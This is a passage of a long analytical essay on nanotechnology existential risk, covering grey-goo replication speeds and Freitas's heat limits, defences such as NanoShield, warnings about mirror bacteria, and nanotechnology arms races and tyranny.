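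People might respond with "blue goo", defensive replicators that hunt down the hostile ones. The commenter warned that when fast replicators compete, a small head start can leave one side vastly outnumbered. How vastly depends on the doubling time. Suppose that each side starts with one machine, that both multiply at the same rate without losses, and that the defenders start a day late:

| Time to double | Attackers per defender after a one-day head start |
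|---|---|
| 1 hour, as for the imagined ants | About 17 million |
| 10,000 seconds, Drexler's limit for nanofactories | About 400 |
| 3 days, the threshold for consequential APM | About 1.3 |

The two slower rates are for factories with purified feedstock and a power supply, so they aren't predictions of how fast machines would replicate in the wild. But they show that the head-start objection is extremely strong if replicators double every hour and has almost no force if they double every three days.

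A late start would offset much of the benefit of better defenders. Blue goo that copied itself every half hour but started a day late would need another day to match the ants in number, and by then there would be about 280 trillion ants, or roughly 35,000 for each person.

A stockpile would help much more. Seventeen million defensive machines, ready when the alarm sounded, would cancel the ants' one-day lead. They would also have to be in the right places and able to recognise an ant, so people would have to design them beforehand. The commenter accepted this, and expected humanity to be fine if people had created well-designed blue goo in advance.

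### Who has to outsmart whom

The outsmarting premise is the main support for harsimony's case, and its phrase "in some sense" doesn't specify where the intelligence has to be. If it has to be in the machines, then grey goo requires AI and fails the no-AI test. But the ants and the virus both suggest that a machine could beat its victims without understanding them. If so, the premise is false, or at least needs support that harsimony doesn't provide.

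The premise is much more plausible if the intelligence can be the designer's rather than the replicator's, because someone who wanted to kill everybody would probably have to anticipate how people would fight back. That requires a clever and well-informed person, or more likely a team, but it doesn't require AI unless people couldn't design the replicator by themselves. The designer's planning doesn't make the replicator intelligent, just as an officer's choice of where to lay a minefield doesn't make the minefield intelligent. A catastrophe caused by this kind of planning therefore passes the no-AI test.

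Perhaps no one would need to be especially clever if the victims were unprepared. A fast replicator with an obvious weakness could still kill people who had no way to exploit that weakness in time, just as a flood can destroy a town that has no levee.

Only the first of these meanings supports the post's title. The reply about resources that people are "actively defending" gets much of its persuasiveness from the other two, because it is hard to deny that an attacker must either plan around a defence or arrive before it exists.

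Harsimony eventually conceded a good deal to the unprepared-victims reading. After the commenter argued that nothing people are doing now would prevent extinction in the fast scenarios, harsimony agreed that humanity should have some kind of goo-resistant shelter and should build a blue-goo defence once nanotechnology is advanced enough. Perhaps people in the shelter could even design the defence after the attack.

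That is sensible advice, but it changes the claim. If people need shelters and defensive replicators to survive mindless goo, then mindless goo could kill them before they have those things. The remaining claim is that replicators without AI could not end humanity once good defences were in place. This may well be true, but it leaves an existential risk without AI until those defences exist.

If the shelter saved 10,000 people but replicators occupied the surface permanently, humanity would escape extinction but still suffer an existential catastrophe. To prevent that, the survivors would need enough equipment and expertise to design blue goo while sealed in, and enough food to last until it worked.

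Relying on future defences is also somewhat circular. The commenter thought people might be able to build a defence, backed by a team, that no simple fixed strategy could defeat, but expected them to do so only if they were seriously worried about grey goo. Anyone who concludes that grey goo is harmless without AI therefore has less reason to pay for the defence that would make it harmless.

Even a defence that could adapt might be beaten without AI, because human attackers can adapt too. People who write computer viruses release new versions when programmers close the old holes, and someone with a nanofactory could release a second kind of ant, as mindless as the first, after the first kind failed. The attackers would need to stay alive and keep their factory running, so they could not be as quick as a machine that changed its own plan, and they would probably fall behind if the defenders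 used advanced AI. But if neither side had advanced AI, the contest would be between two groups of people.

Much of harsimony's position could still hold as a claim about probability. For mindless goo to end humanity, someone who wanted a catastrophe or was very careless would have to build a free-living replicator, which is difficult, and it would have to spread before anyone could stop it. In a later comment on a different discussion, harsimony doubted that any risk other than AI had more than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse. A mindless replicator with a 0.5 percent chance of ending humanity would be consistent with that view, and would still be an existential risk that didn't depend on AI.

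## How fast mindless replicators could consume the biosphere, and what could stop them

The commenter who invented the ants guessed that people might have a few days to react. About twenty years earlier, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) had estimated how quickly free-living replicators could turn the world's living matter into copies of themselves, a process Freitas called "global ecophagy". Robert Freitas was then a research scientist at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build molecular assemblers. He calculated that the process would take about two hours if nothing slowed the machines down. His abstract gives 20 months, and most of the difference comes from waste heat.

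### Growth without limits

Freitas assumed that the machines would consist mainly of diamond-like carbon. Living things would be their obvious food, because organisms contain both carbon and the energy needed to process it. Organisms are about 23 percent carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is about 0.03 percent carbon and most rocks contain little usable chemical energy. He estimated that the biosphere contains 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon, or a little over a trillion tonnes.

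His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kg. It has two robotic arms, each able to place about a million molecules a second, and a simple computer. He estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes and can feed on a much narrower range of materials.

If M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time, the mass after time t is

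M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

For one machine's descendants to weigh as much as all the carbon in the biosphere, their population must grow by a factor of about 7 × 10^32, or roughly e^76. At 100 seconds for each factor of e, that takes 7,600 seconds, or about two hours, if each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it exists. If a machine has to be complete before it can help, the population doubles every 100 seconds instead, and the 109 doublings take about three hours.

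This assumes that every machine always has food within reach. Machines released in one place would first have to spread around the world, which would take about a month if they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second. With evenly spaced release sites, the minimum time is divided by the square root of the number of sites, which gives three days for 100 sites, six hours for 10,000 and 40 minutes for a million. Freitas pointed out that aircraft could scatter the machines in advance. Distance therefore protects much better against an accident at one laboratory than against a well-prepared attacker.

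Some chemical elements might also run short. The nanomachine designs he examined need far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, stretching the two hours to about three and a half days. A shortage of nitrogen could make copying up to 19 times slower, though a designer could probably choose materials that need less of it.

### The heat limit

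None of these limits would delay a determined attacker for long, but heat might. Breaking chemical bonds and making new ones releases heat, and if too many machines work at once, they overheat the biomass they feed on.

Freitas treated the Earth as a warm ball that can lose heat only by radiating it into space. At a steady temperature, the heat coming in from the machines and the sun equals the heat going out:

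P_machines + P_sun = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, about the value for soot, and left out the greenhouse effect. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10^17 watts, which on its own gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8°C.

The last doubling is the hardest, because half of all the machines get built in it. If that doubling releases energy E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the temperature above T is

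t_last = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun)

If the machines could warm the Earth by 4°C, which Freitas thought was near the threshold at which climate scientists would notice immediately, they could release about 10^16 watts of heat, given that the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10^17 watts at 285 K. He used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) if nobody tried hard to save energy. Converting 5 × 10^15 kg of biomass would therefore release 5 × 10^23 joules, which at 10^16 watts would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. The earlier heat-limited doublings would take about as long again in total, although the abstract gives 20 months for the whole process.

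The answer depends heavily on how efficient the machines are and how much heat they can tolerate. These are Freitas's times for the last doubling:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory if nearly every step in the process were reversible. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and he expected any machine complicated enough to digest wild plants and animals to waste a lot of energy.

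Heat would limit the replicators' growth early. With a copying time of 100 seconds, an energy use of 100 MJ/kg and a temperature ceiling of 27°C, they would reach a total mass of 50 million tonnes in under two hours. That is only 0.001 percent of the world's biomass, but heat would limit their growth from then on, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

The oceans could in principle absorb all this heat with little warming, but the machines would be mostly on land, in the vegetation they were eating, and air carries heat away poorly.

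The 20-month estimate is probably too long, however. Freitas multiplied 100 MJ per kilogram of finished machinery by the weight of the entire biomass, but only the carbon in that biomass could become machines. Counting just the carbon cuts the estimate to under five months. He also calculated that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat in the 20-month estimate, which again suggests a shorter time. Heat would still limit how fast the replicators could spread, but people would get much less warning.

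Replicators could stay cool by working very slowly, but they would still have to eat biomass faster than it regrows. Freitas thought this would mean eating between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass every year. Consuming the biosphere at that rate would take many years, during which people could find the machines by looking for them directly.

### Machines in the sea, air and rock

Replicators might also multiply on something other than living things and attack the biosphere later. Freitas's "gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, using methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. In the ocean, these contain over ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. He calculated that the machines would give off detectable heat when they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, having used less than a billionth of that carbon. The temperature of the bottom 100 metres of water would change by 1°C. Instruments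 could already measure such a change in 2000, but someone would have to be taking measurements across the seabed.

"Gray dust" would float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and power from sunlight. It closely resembles the airborne mould that one of harsimony's commenters described. Freitas estimates that the smallest machine able to survive the sun's ultraviolet light would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and essentially all of it after 2.0 days. Instruments could detect the 1 percent dimming, but only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Dust monitors like those in chip factories might detect a hundred-millionth of the final population if they could tell the machines from ordinary dust. At the same growth rate, that would give about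 14 hours' warning.

Once the dust covered the sky, the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. Left alone, they would use up the carbon dioxide in another 72 days, and plants would be in darkness the whole time. Freitas proposed clearing the air with robots that do not copy themselves, each towing a piece of microscopic net. A million launch sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kg of these robots, which together could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. People could survive a day or two of darkness.

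The slowest of these machines, "gray lichen", would build itself from rock using solar power. Even under ideal conditions, it would take about 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere, and regular soil sampling should reveal it long before then.

### Killing people without eating the biosphere

Someone who wanted to end humanity would not need machines that consume the whole biosphere. Freitas described a two-phase attack in which the machines first multiply as inconspicuously as possible, then stop replicating and only destroy.

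He calculated that machines making up 0.06% of a person's weight, or about 42 grams, could kill in one second by drilling through tissue. A slower attack would need fewer machines, and by his formula, killing in a day would take only about 0.14 grams per person, or around 1,100 tonnes for eight billion people. That is about a twentieth of the amount he thought sensors could detect on the seabed, and a tiny fraction of the 50 million tonnes at which heat would begin to slow growth in his 27°C example.

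The machines would still have to reach everybody, including people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, but heat would not prevent that. The heat limit is a good reason to doubt that goo could consume the biosphere in an afternoon, but it gives much less reason to think that humanity would survive an attack.

To defend against such attacks, Freitas imagined about 10^21 microscopic robots that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, looking for intruders. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power. He thought the defenders would have advantages because they could build their machines in advance, the machines would not have to copy themselves during the fight, and it is easier to break a complex machine than to build one. Once the killing began, though, only the advance preparation would still be fully effective.

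His reassurance therefore depended on people preparing defences. He wrote that the most important limit on ecophagy is "our determination and readiness to stop" the replicators, and he assumed that the defenders' nanotechnology would be about as sophisticated as the attackers'. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on free-living artificial replicators other than biological ones, constant infrared surveillance from satellites, and a long research programme on defences.

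### Detection and defence

The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He thanked Freitas for adding hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities, but thought Freitas's conclusion was highly misleading.

Finney called the 20-month scenario absurd because it makes sense only if the goo is meant to take over the biosphere unnoticed. People would notice the destruction of New York even if they detected no warming. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Freitas's point was that there is a trade-off between speed and stealth, with faster replicators being detected sooner. But if people will notice in any case, an attacker has little reason to choose slow replicators, and the faster scenarios in the lower rows of the table are more worrying.

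Finney also objected to the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler had estimated it for systems whose designers didn't care much about waste heat, but the designer of a stealthy weapon would care a great deal. Plants already use only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ/kg, Finney noted, the seven-month scenario would take about three weeks. He added that replicators using Drexler's best theoretical design could consume the biosphere in minutes, and cited an extreme case of 76 seconds. That case requires machines that copy themselves in one second, which Freitas had called probably unachievable.

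The more damaging criticism is that detecting goo does not stop it. Finney objected that the paper gives defenders machines that can inspect every cell on the planet, but gives attackers machines less efficient than grass. A worldwide inspection system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and he thought goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone finished building it.

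Some of the monitoring Freitas proposed needs no nanotechnology, since satellites and soil samples would do. But he described no comparably simple way of destroying the machines. If dangerous replicators came before defensive nanotechnology, people might have good warning of them but be unable to stop them.

### NanoShield and the danger of a shield

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, later adopted the idea of a worldwide defence. Freitas and Michael Vassar wrote its NanoShield proposal in 2006, partly in response to Freitas's earlier calculations. Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) shows that the plan was far from a working defence. A spokesman said that the foundation would not pay for orbiting lasers in the near future. The first goal was to fund one $30,000 theoretical study by Freitas.

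In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas considered whether diamond-based replicators could work outdoors at all. He explained that the reactions for building diamond atom by atom looked extremely reliable at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but that several key steps might fail irreversibly at room temperature. One misplaced atom can ruin a part, and a microscopic machine has no room for the error checking or spare production lines that a nanofactory could contain. A nanofactory could also include a small refrigerator. If he was right, diamond-based replicators might be physically impossible outdoors even though nanofactories are possible.

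This would be very good news, but it would not cover every kind of replicator. Bacteria copy themselves at room temperature using a different chemistry, which a designer could borrow from.

In Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that Drexler's proposed "immune system for the biosphere" might be as dangerous as the replicators it was meant to stop, because nothing could prevent it from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere itself. Freitas's preference for defensive robots that cannot copy themselves partly addresses this worry, because a faulty batch could not multiply. But a fleet that mistook healthy cells for intruders could still do terrible damage, and whoever controlled it would have machines able to enter any cell of any person on Earth.

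Freitas's paper did not persuade Joy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he complained in late 2000 that such a shield looked too "outlandishly dangerous" for anyone to deploy. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. Freitas and Merkle replied in the book that a ban on molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might build defences. They wanted to ban only the dangerous kinds of replicator. By late 2003 Joy had moved somewhat closer to their view, saying that people should do whatever they could to give "the good guys" a head start.

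### Replicators that changed the planet

Freitas and Merkle also point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people have always lived among replicators, from viruses to horses, and have managed the risks successfully. This is some evidence that people could manage artificial replicators too, but it is weaker than it looks, because people evolved alongside the existing replicators and nobody would be alive to report on one that had killed everyone.

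The longer history of life is less comforting. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, counts this and the origin of life as two times when something like grey goo has already happened. Nielsen thinks that an easily made goo with no good defence is plausible, and that preventing its development might be the only protection.

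The Azolla event is a milder case. About 49 million years ago, Azolla, a small floating fern that can double its mass in a few days, spread across an almost landlocked Arctic Ocean. Dead ferns sank and took their carbon with them, which may have helped to cool the planet. The process lasted around 800,000 years.

One gram of the fern Azolla, doubling every three days without limit, would outweigh today's entire biosphere in about six months. It never came close, because its growth depended on nutrients and on how much of the Arctic had fresh water at the surface. Freitas was right to expect such limits to matter far more than the doubling time.

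Both cases show that mindless replicators can change the whole planet, but not that they could overcome human efforts to stop them, since people would have had hundreds of thousands of years to respond to the fern.

### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium, a replicator that could harm people much faster, may be only decades away. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would do the reverse.

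In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

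Most living things would have no defense against such a bacterium. It would lack grey goo's abilities, but it would not need to copy itself in 100 seconds or eat everything it touched, so Freitas's heat limit would not apply to it.

The warning also supports Finney's point about defence. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses could protect some people and places but would almost certainly not stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. They don't trust built-in safeguards either. The Foresight Guidelines, safety rules that nanotechnologists drew up in 1999 and 2000, suggested making replicators depend on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. Biologists could give mirror bacteria a similar dependence, but Adamala and colleagues expect that evolution or human error could defeat it, and that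 other people could make versions without it.

Mirror bacteria are a plausible existential risk but far from a proven one, because all this is a prediction about an organism that does not exist. The direct evidence on immunity comes from mirror proteins, which resist normal processing by immune cells and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Whole bacteria might behave differently. Mirror bacteria would also be unable to use many common nutrients, so it is reasonable to doubt that they would thrive in the wild, though the authors believe that a wide range of environments contain enough food they could use. The authors also do not claim that everyone would die.

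However, the people raising the alarm had little to gain from it. Most began as sceptics, and some had wanted to make mirror organisms themselves. The lead author, Katarzyna Adamala, had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Other scientists responded quickly. In spring 2025, two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a February meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. The US National Academies were conducting an independent study, and organisers had planned further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

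There seems to be broad agreement that mirror life should not exist. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this. There is less agreement on which related research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce by themselves, so the 38 want most of that work to continue, with controls only on a few steps that lead towards a whole organism. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

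Estimates of how long people have to decide vary. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the authors, who thinks mirror life is probably quite a long way off. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, gives 10 to 30 years. The guide was published in November 2026 to give officials a shared set of facts, and it still described the policy discussions as "emerging".

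The biologists are closer to Joy's relinquishment than to Freitas's shield. They want to keep the technology out of reach because they doubt that any defence would work once it was available. The Think Global Health article says it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker once mirror bacteria became feasible, although the attacker would still need a great deal of money and expertise.

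## Nanotechnology weapons in human hands

Very few people want to destroy the biosphere, and a free-living replicator would be nearly useless to an army because it would threaten both sides. But most governments prepare for war, and a nanofactory could give an army more and better weapons than its enemies have. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) quotes the 2004 paper by Drexler and Phoenix, which argued that manufacturing does not need runaway replicators. They expected weapons to be easier to build than such replicators and to attract more investment, so they wanted people to treat the danger as a problem of military competition and arms control.

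Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder developed the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book. Two dangers worried them far more than the rest: a global war fought with nanotechnology weapons, and domination by governments that had them. They thought there was a high chance that at least one would happen before 2100. Neither danger requires a machine that can sustain itself in the wild or an AI that decides to attack.

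### From one factory to an arsenal

In *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), GiveWell's notes from an interview for Open Philanthropy, Phoenix gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day. In a month it could become a billion factories, which could then all switch to making weapons with hardly any workers.

New weapons would also take less time to develop. Engineers could build a prototype of a new design within hours, and it would cost no more than a mass-produced copy. Phoenix and Treder expected designers to take more chances because a failed attempt would waste so little time and money. Once a design worked, its owner could send the file to every factory at once.

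Even fairly conventional products could be dangerous. Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that the most worrying products would include centrifuges for enriching uranium and new kinds of drones. Fissile material is very difficult and expensive to make, so cheap centrifuges could bring nuclear weapons within reach of many more countries. Phoenix also suggested mosquito-like machines that inject a deadly substance. He and Treder imagined small robots that would lie in wait like landmines, scatter like cluster bombs, and force everyone nearby to wear cumbersome protection, as poison gas does.

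Other countries can usually spot a nuclear weapons programme because it is slow and expensive. Phoenix and Treder say a starter nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. Its owner could use it to build larger nanofactories.

A large build-up would be much harder to hide because it would use so much energy. Phoenix estimated that a primitive nanofactory would need about 200 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of product. If each of the billion factories weighed a kilogram, the last day's doubling would take about 100 terawatt-hours, more than the world's power stations generate in a day. The factories might make their own solar panels, but at an average of 40 watts per square metre, the panels would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. A country could probably hide its designs and the early doublings, but satellites would see the rest. Terrorists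 would need far fewer weapons, so their energy use would do little to expose them.

### Why a small lead could start a war

A head start matters for factories just as it does for competing replicators. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, considered machinery that could copy itself in as little as 15 minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would face a rival with 16 times as much equipment. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

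The advantage would not last, because the leading government's growth would slow as it ran short of materials or energy, and a rival with similar resources would catch up. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage quickly or lose it, and its rivals would know this.

Phoenix and Treder thought that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. In their scenario, every government believes that the first country to get nanofactories will attack the others to stop them from getting their own. A country that gets nanofactories without being attacked can then infer that it is first, which gives it a reason to strike immediately. They wanted this kind of argument examined carefully, because governments that believed it might start needless wars even if it was wrong.

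Gubrud doubted that any country would get very far ahead in nanotechnology. Developing it a few years early would cost a great deal, rivals would probably be close behind, and nuclear weapons would make anyone hesitate to attack. But he thought governments would race anyway, because each would fear a rival pulling ahead.

Phoenix and Treder argued that a nanotechnology arms race might not end in a stalemate as the nuclear one did. The Cold War had only two main players, while many countries might own nanofactories. The balance of power could also shift much faster. Countries that made everything at home would trade less, so they would have less to lose by going to war. The victor could also rebuild cheaply.

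The nuclear stalemate also depended on missile submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find and destroy in a first strike. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make anything as large as a submarine impossible to hide. The two sides' miniature weapons would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit, so close together that whoever fired first could destroy much of the opposing force before it could respond.

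The physicist Jürgen Altmann looked for ways to prevent a nanotechnology arms race. His *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) covers military research in the United States and elsewhere, possible weapons and countermeasures, and preventive arms control, which means restricting weapons before anyone deploys them. Treder's review of Altmann's 2006 book on the subject, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a technology that "could trigger a new arms race".

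These predictions are hard to assess because nobody has designed the weapons in detail. Phoenix told GiveWell that attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them, but in their chapter he and Treder call the balance between offence and defence one of the biggest unanswered questions. If defence were easier, many armed countries could coexist.

The chapter's timetable also looks outdated. Phoenix and Treder thought that nanofactories might exist before 2020 if somebody started a substantial programme around 2010, but nobody did. They added that the technology would matter less if it came only in 2040 or 2050, because other inventions would already have achieved much of what it offered. They considered such a long delay implausible, but it no longer looks implausible. Kosal notes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the promised new class of weapons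 "remains to be realized".

### Fanatics and frightened governments

A terrorist with a nanofactory would be dangerous because of unusual motives, while a government might attack for quite ordinary ones. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, offers a way to keep these problems apart. He considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people had far stronger policing or global governance than they have now, and he describes four ways it could happen. The nanotechnology examples here are not his, though Phoenix and Treder mention the last two:

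| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Possible nanotechnology example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ("easy nukes") | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone with a nanofactory can download and make a deadly swarm |
| Type-2a ("safe first strike") | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something hugely destructive | A government attacks before its rival's factories catch up |
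| Type-2b ("worse global warming") | Very many people each do a little damage | Waste heat from billions of nanofactories disrupts the climate |
| Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresaw | A well-meant planetary engineering project ruins the environment |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. How many of them would have to succeed to cause a global catastrophe depends on the weapon. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough. Nobody knows where nanotechnology weapons would fall between these cases. Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*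 quotes Bill Joy, who feared a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

These individuals might not need much skill. Phoenix and Treder point out that an unrestricted nanofactory would make its owner any weapon in its files. Freitas describes a similar situation with computer viruses, where an Austrian programmer put a program online in 2003 that asked users to name a virus and choose what it should destroy, then produced the finished file. Drexler has suggested designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products that excludes weapons. That would stop casual misuse, but one unrestricted factory could make more unrestricted factories.

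Groups larger than a terrorist cell and smaller than a state might also acquire nanotechnology weapons. Treder warned in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) of repeated coups and civil wars as rival groups within a country armed themselves.

A Type-2a disaster would not require fanatics. Bostrom illustrates it by imagining a Cold War in which both sides could easily track each other's missile submarines, so that whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed. Gubrud had predicted that nanotechnology would create a similar situation.

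Terrorism and first strikes by states need different remedies. A state that could watch everyone inside its borders might stop terrorists, but it would still have a reason to attack its rivals. Only some reliable form of global governance would remove that reason. Changing people's minds would help more with governments than with terrorists. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, whereas calming a few powerful governments could make a first strike much less likely.

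Bostrom deliberately sets his threshold below existential catastrophe. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 percent of the world's people die, about 1.2 billion today, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Nanotechnology could make the world vulnerable to such devastation without threatening humanity's long-term future.

### The case that nanotechnology could make war less dangerous

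Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, think people may have overstated the military danger. They assess APM by adding up its effects on different parts of society:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

V is the total value of APM, and the other terms are its value for material wealth (G), the environment (ε), military affairs (M), non-military surveillance (Σ), AI (A), space travel (S) and everything else (X). Umbrello and Baum judge whether each effect would be good or bad and roughly how large, but they don't assign numbers. They acknowledge that a simple sum may miss interactions between sectors. That omission could be serious here, because the solar panels that helped the climate could also power an arms build-up.

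One argument that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could reduce military dangers starts from the fact that only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. Most states now want accurate weapons that do little unintended damage, and APM could make such weapons cheap. Russia and the United States might then feel able to give up their nuclear arsenals, which would remove the danger of a nuclear winter. Better sensors could also help inspectors enforce treaties and find hidden weapons.

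Umbrello and Baum worry more about terrorists and rogue states. They think the harm such actors could do with APM might cancel out the benefit of nuclear disarmament. They tentatively judge that the military effects would be good on balance, because few rogue actors want to destroy the world and better surveillance could stop some of those who do. Across all sectors, they lean towards thinking APM would be beneficial, mainly because it could do so much to address climate change, but they reach no definite conclusion.

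Phoenix also sees some grounds for hope. He told GiveWell that people have left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone, and that petrol might once have sounded like a frightening weapon but never became a major threat.

The historical argument is not very reassuring, though. An arms race between just two countries produced about 70,000 nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Accuracy has a drawback too, because accurate weapons can destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. A country that feared this might build more nuclear weapons, as Gubrud expected of countries that fell behind in the race.

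APM could be beneficial on balance and still pose an existential risk. For example, it could prevent several wars but have a small chance of causing one that ended humanity's future. Few people want to destroy the world, but that is reassuring only if each of them can do limited damage.

### Extinction, recovery and permanent tyranny

Governments usually fight to gain or keep something, which gives them little reason to kill everyone. Phoenix and Treder feared that many states, groups and even individuals could gain the ability "to destroy all unprotected humans", but some people would have protection. Gubrud thought the same manufacturing systems that could make the weapons could also dig deep shelters with sealed air supplies for a country's whole population, perhaps within days.

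States might come closer to causing extinction by accident. Radiation damages nanoscale machines, so a country facing a superior swarm might rely on nuclear weapons to stop it. Gubrud estimated that a country with the resources of the United States could make hundreds of thousands of warheads with conventional technology, and he could easily imagine millions with nanotechnology. He also described enormous radiological devices that would poison whole regions to disable enemy machines, killing the people there as a side effect, but he did not show that such a war would reach everyone in a sealed shelter.

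Survivors who still had a nanofactory, its files and a power source could rebuild much faster than the survivors of any earlier war. Those without them would be far worse off, especially if leftover weapons kept killing people for years, as landmines do.

A war might also leave most people alive under a government they could never remove. Phoenix and Treder, like Bostrom, count this as a terminal catastrophe. Bostrom proposed in 2006 that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could let one country or group of countries subjugate the rest. Umbrello and Baum note that surveillance could help such a government keep control.

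The economist Bryan Caplan replied in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that modern communications made it very unlikely that the first country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. He also doubted that better surveillance would make tyranny last longer. Stalin and Mao were secure in power even while millions starved. Their systems softened after they died because their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Surveillance can catch ordinary dissidents, but the greater threat to these regimes was a secret doubter near the top of the party.

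The objection about secrecy is weaker for nanofactories than for most inventions. Even if the design leaked within a year, a country whose factories doubled in number every few days could have won by then. The objection is stronger if Gubrud was right that several countries would get the technology at nearly the same time.

Caplan is much less reassuring about how long a world tyranny would last. With no free countries left, its leaders would have nothing better to compare their system to. He also expects future technology to provide tools that earlier tyrannies lacked, such as brain scans that expose doubters or medicine that keeps the leader alive.

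Nanotechnology might provide medicine that stops aging, and a dictator who did not age might never need a successor. Freitas has proposed microscopic robots that would replace damaged chromosomes inside cells. But to be permanent, a regime would need almost no risk of falling. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

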